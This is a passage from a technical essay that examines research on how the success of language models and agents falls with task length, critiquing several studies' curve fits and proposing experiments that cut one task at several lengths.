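The correct history matters more for the shape of the success curve because it gives the step success rate r directly and lets every run reach turn 100. Ordinary runs with harder numbers tend to drop out early, which would hide part of any decline in r.

Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, can bend the success curve only for tasks that allow repairs. If a single error is fatal, the run has already failed when the effect begins.

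The steps are not perfectly equal in difficulty, since the total tends to grow. After 100 turns it is typically in the hundreds, so the model adds longer numbers than at the start. This could explain some of the decline after a correct history. It is less likely to explain the effect of errors, because that comparison holds the turn number fixed.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trains models to aim for success instead of continuing the text, or because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, which fits the second explanation.

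Another experiment put many words into a single turn and searched for the largest number of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Among models from 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that answered directly managed six at most. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate, the rate would be about one error per 10,000 steps. But the search finds only one point on each model's curve, so it gives no evidence about the curve's shape.

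### Curves steeper than an exponential

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured success on problems of many lengths. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. The study tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length.

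The exponential curve fitted far worse than the alternatives on all 19 combinations of model and task. The best fit on 14 of them was a Weibull curve (Hou and colleagues call it a stretched exponential), and its shape parameter κ must be above 1, since success fell faster than an exponential. A rough estimate of κ comes from dividing the difference between the lengths at which success is 80% and 20% by the length at which it is 50%. This ratio is 2 for an exponential curve. It ranged from 0.61 to 1.55 across the 19 measured curves, which corresponds to κ between about 1.3 and 3.1.

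Differences between problems can't explain this, because mixing makes a pooled curve shallower. The curves for individual problems should be at least as steep.

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent, but their results are also consistent with independent errors. In the formula they adopt, the error rate depends on the total length of the string, not on the position within it. If every letter of a 100-letter string had the same elevated error rate, independently of the others, success would still fall faster than an exponential as strings got longer. Long strings might be harder from the first letter, perhaps because it is easier to lose one's place in them. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so a prompt with 100-letter strings required 1,000 letters in one reply. Comparing the first ten letters of long strings with complete ten-letter strings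 would show whether errors build up or start early.

The mechanism is also unsettled. Hou and colleagues describe the errors with a model from the physics of magnets, in which whether one position is correct randomly affects whether each of the others is. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so long strings are more prone to error. They acknowledge that the sharp drop depends on assuming that the effect of each pair doesn't weaken as the string grows. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead propose that small errors in the attention mechanism, which a model uses to draw on earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it fitted the accuracy of three models well on most of the repetitive tasks they tested.

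Splitting the work gives clearer evidence that length itself reduces reliability. Under the uniform-step model, dividing a task between two prompts would not change the chance of success. When Hou and colleagues split the Pauli strings and combined the partial answers, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The same kind of step was therefore more reliable in a shorter prompt. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less under the strictest scoring, partly because it often made mistakes when combining correct partial answers.

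A long session doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the agent can clear out its history. In *Beyond Compaction*, an agent marks the structure of its work as it goes, and the system uses these marks to drop material that is no longer needed. The agent completed 89 tasks in one session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task. With so few tasks, a loss of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The tasks also didn't build on one another, so the result shows the effect of a long history but not how errors compound.

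Unlike METR's tasks, the repeated-operation experiments give the models no feedback on their work. A software agent can run its code, see a test fail and fix the mistake. If such repairs make the hazard fall during real tasks, an experiment with letter strings will not detect it.

### Nine models and a puzzling projection

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found results closer to the uniform-step model. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of synthetic task: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links with a tool. Mittal fitted a geometric curve (rⁿ), a threshold and a straight line to each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of them, and the threshold in the other eight.

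This doesn't contradict the steeper curves that Hou and colleagues found. A Weibull curve with κ = 1.5 looks more like a geometric curve than like a straight line or a sudden drop, so the geometric curve could fit better than those two without fitting well. Mittal did not test a Weibull curve or a mixture.

Every step in the chain of links is the same, inspecting a node to find the next one. Results on this task suggest that some success curves are steeper.

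| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

If Qwen2.5-72B succeeds 87% of the time at eight steps, a constant hazard predicts 76% at sixteen, but the measured rate is 13%. These figures are too rough to read closely, however. The last row shows success rising with length, though a chain of equal steps can't become easier as it gets longer, and all the reported rates are multiples of 1/15, so each figure probably comes from only 15 runs.

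Mittal argues that the hazard rises within runs, citing a drop in mean step accuracy from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. But these averages appear to include steps after the first error, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recover from an error. A constant hazard can produce the same pattern. Suppose each of 30 steps has a 95% chance of success until the first error, and every later step counts as wrong. Average accuracy is then 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten.

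Mittal's other clue is that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through. A constant hazard would also put the first error there, on average, if about 12% of runs succeeded.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the history's length. When the agent saw only a shortened history, success fell more steeply with each doubling of the number of steps. Putting all the instructions into one turn left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and context length does not. But a shortened history can lack information the agent needs, so the steeper decline doesn't show that long histories are harmless. Deleting the history helped in Sinha and colleagues' task, where the model needed only the current total from earlier turns.

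Mittal's projection to longer tasks doesn't match the method Mittal describes, which applies the geometric law to a mean step success rate of 0.61. That would give 0.61⁸, or 2%, at eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%. No other single rate fits either, since 42% at eight steps requires a rate of 0.897 and the 24% reported at a hundred steps requires 0.986.

Averaging over unlike combinations of model and task would produce a decline this slow. For example, let r vary according to a beta distribution with mean 0.61, in which about a quarter of the combinations have r above 0.99 and about a fifth have r below 0.1:

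| Steps | 0.61ⁿ | Mittal's projection | Average over the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 42% | 40% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 36% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | 0.00004% | 30% | 31% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 24% | 24% |

The match is close, but it took one adjustable parameter, and the paper doesn't describe any such averaging. Mittal may have calculated the figures in another way. If they are averages, the projected 24% at a hundred steps would mean that a minority of combinations nearly always succeed and most of the others nearly always fail, so it would not describe a typical agent.

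### Different tasks at every length

*Beyond pass@1* claims that success falls faster than the geometric law predicts, although its own averages level off. The study used 99 tasks in each of four bands, grouped by how long the tasks take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and longer. Mean success over ten models was 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1%, from the shortest band to the longest.

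The claim rests mainly on individual models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The paper treats a long task as about four times a short one, which gives a prediction of 0.758⁴, or 33%, and the model achieved only 22.2%. But Qwen3 30B is not representative:

| Model | Short tasks | Short rate to the fourth power | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
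| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Average of all ten models | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this prediction, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse. Raising the overall average of 76.3% to the fourth power gives 34%, but that benchmark is too low because it ignores the differences between models. The paper's claim is better supported for medium tasks. If these are twice as long as short ones, six of the ten models fell below the geometric prediction, though GLM-4.5 Air did so by less than a percentage point.

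The factor of four is doubtful. A task of at least 30 minutes takes a person at least six times as long as a task of at most 5 minutes. With a factor of six, the geometric prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, and even that model's result no longer falls below the prediction. The factor could be much smaller if length is measured in agent steps. Document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people equally long need 15 to 25.

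Each length band contains different tasks, so neither comparison reveals a hazard. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 37.4% of long tasks and 54.5% of very long ones. Adding steps that must all succeed can't raise a task's success rate, so the very long tasks must have been easier for this model in some other way. The mix of work also matters. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

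One of the paper's observations suggests that longer tasks fail more often because they are harder, rather than because errors accumulate. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that errors are correlated between steps, but a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors. The longer tasks may have had harder or longer first subtasks.

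### Sorting runs by the number of actions

Agents' logs show how many actions each run took, so it is tempting to plot success against that number instead of estimating a task's length in advance. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, provide such data for DeepSeek-v4-flash, which had a nominal budget of 100 actions per task:

| Actions taken | Searching a fixed set of documents | Fixing software bugs |
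|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 279 of 287 (97%) | 39 of 46 (85%) |
| 61–100 | 24 of 170 (14%) | 34 of 98 (35%) |

An agent stops when it thinks it has the answer and carries on when it doesn't, so the number of actions is partly a result of success or failure. This pattern therefore doesn't show that the success curve is steep or that the agent becomes unreliable after 60 actions.

The effect can be extreme even if every task is equally hard and the agent never gets worse. For example, an agent that has a 2% chance of finding the answer with each action, stops when it finds it, and gives up after 100 actions will succeed 87% of the time. Its success rate is 100% for runs of fewer than 100 actions but only 2% for runs that use all 100, even though the hundredth action is as likely to find the answer as the first.

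Comparing two agents at the same number of actions has the same flaw. Wang, Pneg and Wang report that on the bug-fixing tasks, their new method succeeded in 50% of runs with 61 to 100 actions, compared with 35% for the standard agent, but they warn that these figures don't show a benefit from working longer. The two groups contain different tasks, because each agent's own behaviour determined which of its runs became long.

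### The same task cut at several lengths

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to fix the length before each run and vary it within one job. They could split a 40-step job into three tasks that all start at the first step and end after step 10, 20 or 40, where the result can be checked. An agent would then attempt each task many times.

The earlier pool of tasks, half with r = 0.99 and half with r = 0.9, shows what this adds:

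| | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy task | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Each hard task | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Pooled success | 63% | 47% | 34% |

Identical tasks with a falling hazard could produce the same pooled row, but success rates on individual tasks distinguish the two cases. With a constant hazard, a task's success rate at 20 steps is the square of its rate at 10 steps, whether the task is easy (0.904² = 0.82) or hard (0.349² = 0.12). For each of the identical tasks, the 20-step rate would be 47%, well above 0.627² = 39%. The second ten steps are safer than the first ten if the 20-step rate is above the square, and riskier if it is below.

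Zhao's evidence for a rising hazard depends on the assumption that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties. Cutting the same tasks at several lengths guarantees that the mix is the same.

The comparison needs many runs, which can be spread across many tasks. If success at ten steps is 50%, a constant hazard predicts 25% at twenty, while a single-task κ of 1.5 predicts 14% and a κ of 0.8 predicts 30%. Distinguishing a κ of 1.5 from a constant hazard at the usual significance level takes roughly 150 runs at each length, and distinguishing a κ of 0.8 takes roughly 700. Researchers should estimate the square of the ten-step success rate from pairs of runs on the same task, as Yao and colleagues do for pass^2.

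A result below the square would still have several possible causes. The agent might get worse as it works, the second half might contain a hard step, or the longer version might be harder from the start. Two further versions of the experiment would help:

- Give the agent the full 40-step job but also check its work after step 10. If it has made more errors by then than agents that received only the first ten steps, the longer assignment is harder from the start.
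- Start some runs at step 20, from a state that someone has checked, with either a short or a long error-free history. If steps 21 to 40 go equally badly with both, those steps are hard. If they go worse with the long history, the work already done is causing the trouble.

When the steps are interchangeable, as in updating 40 similar files, researchers can also shuffle them so that hard steps fall equally often in each half of the task. The step limit and token budget should grow with the length of the task. Otherwise, the longest version will fail more often because the agent runs out of steps or tokens. *Beyond pass@1* may have this problem, since it allowed every run the same 120,000 input tokens.

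Some tasks can't be shortened this way. The first hour of an eight-hour research problem may produce nothing checkable, and METR deliberately chooses tasks that people can't easily divide. Researchers could still record where each repeated run of these tasks goes wrong, but they would have no shorter version to compare the runs with.
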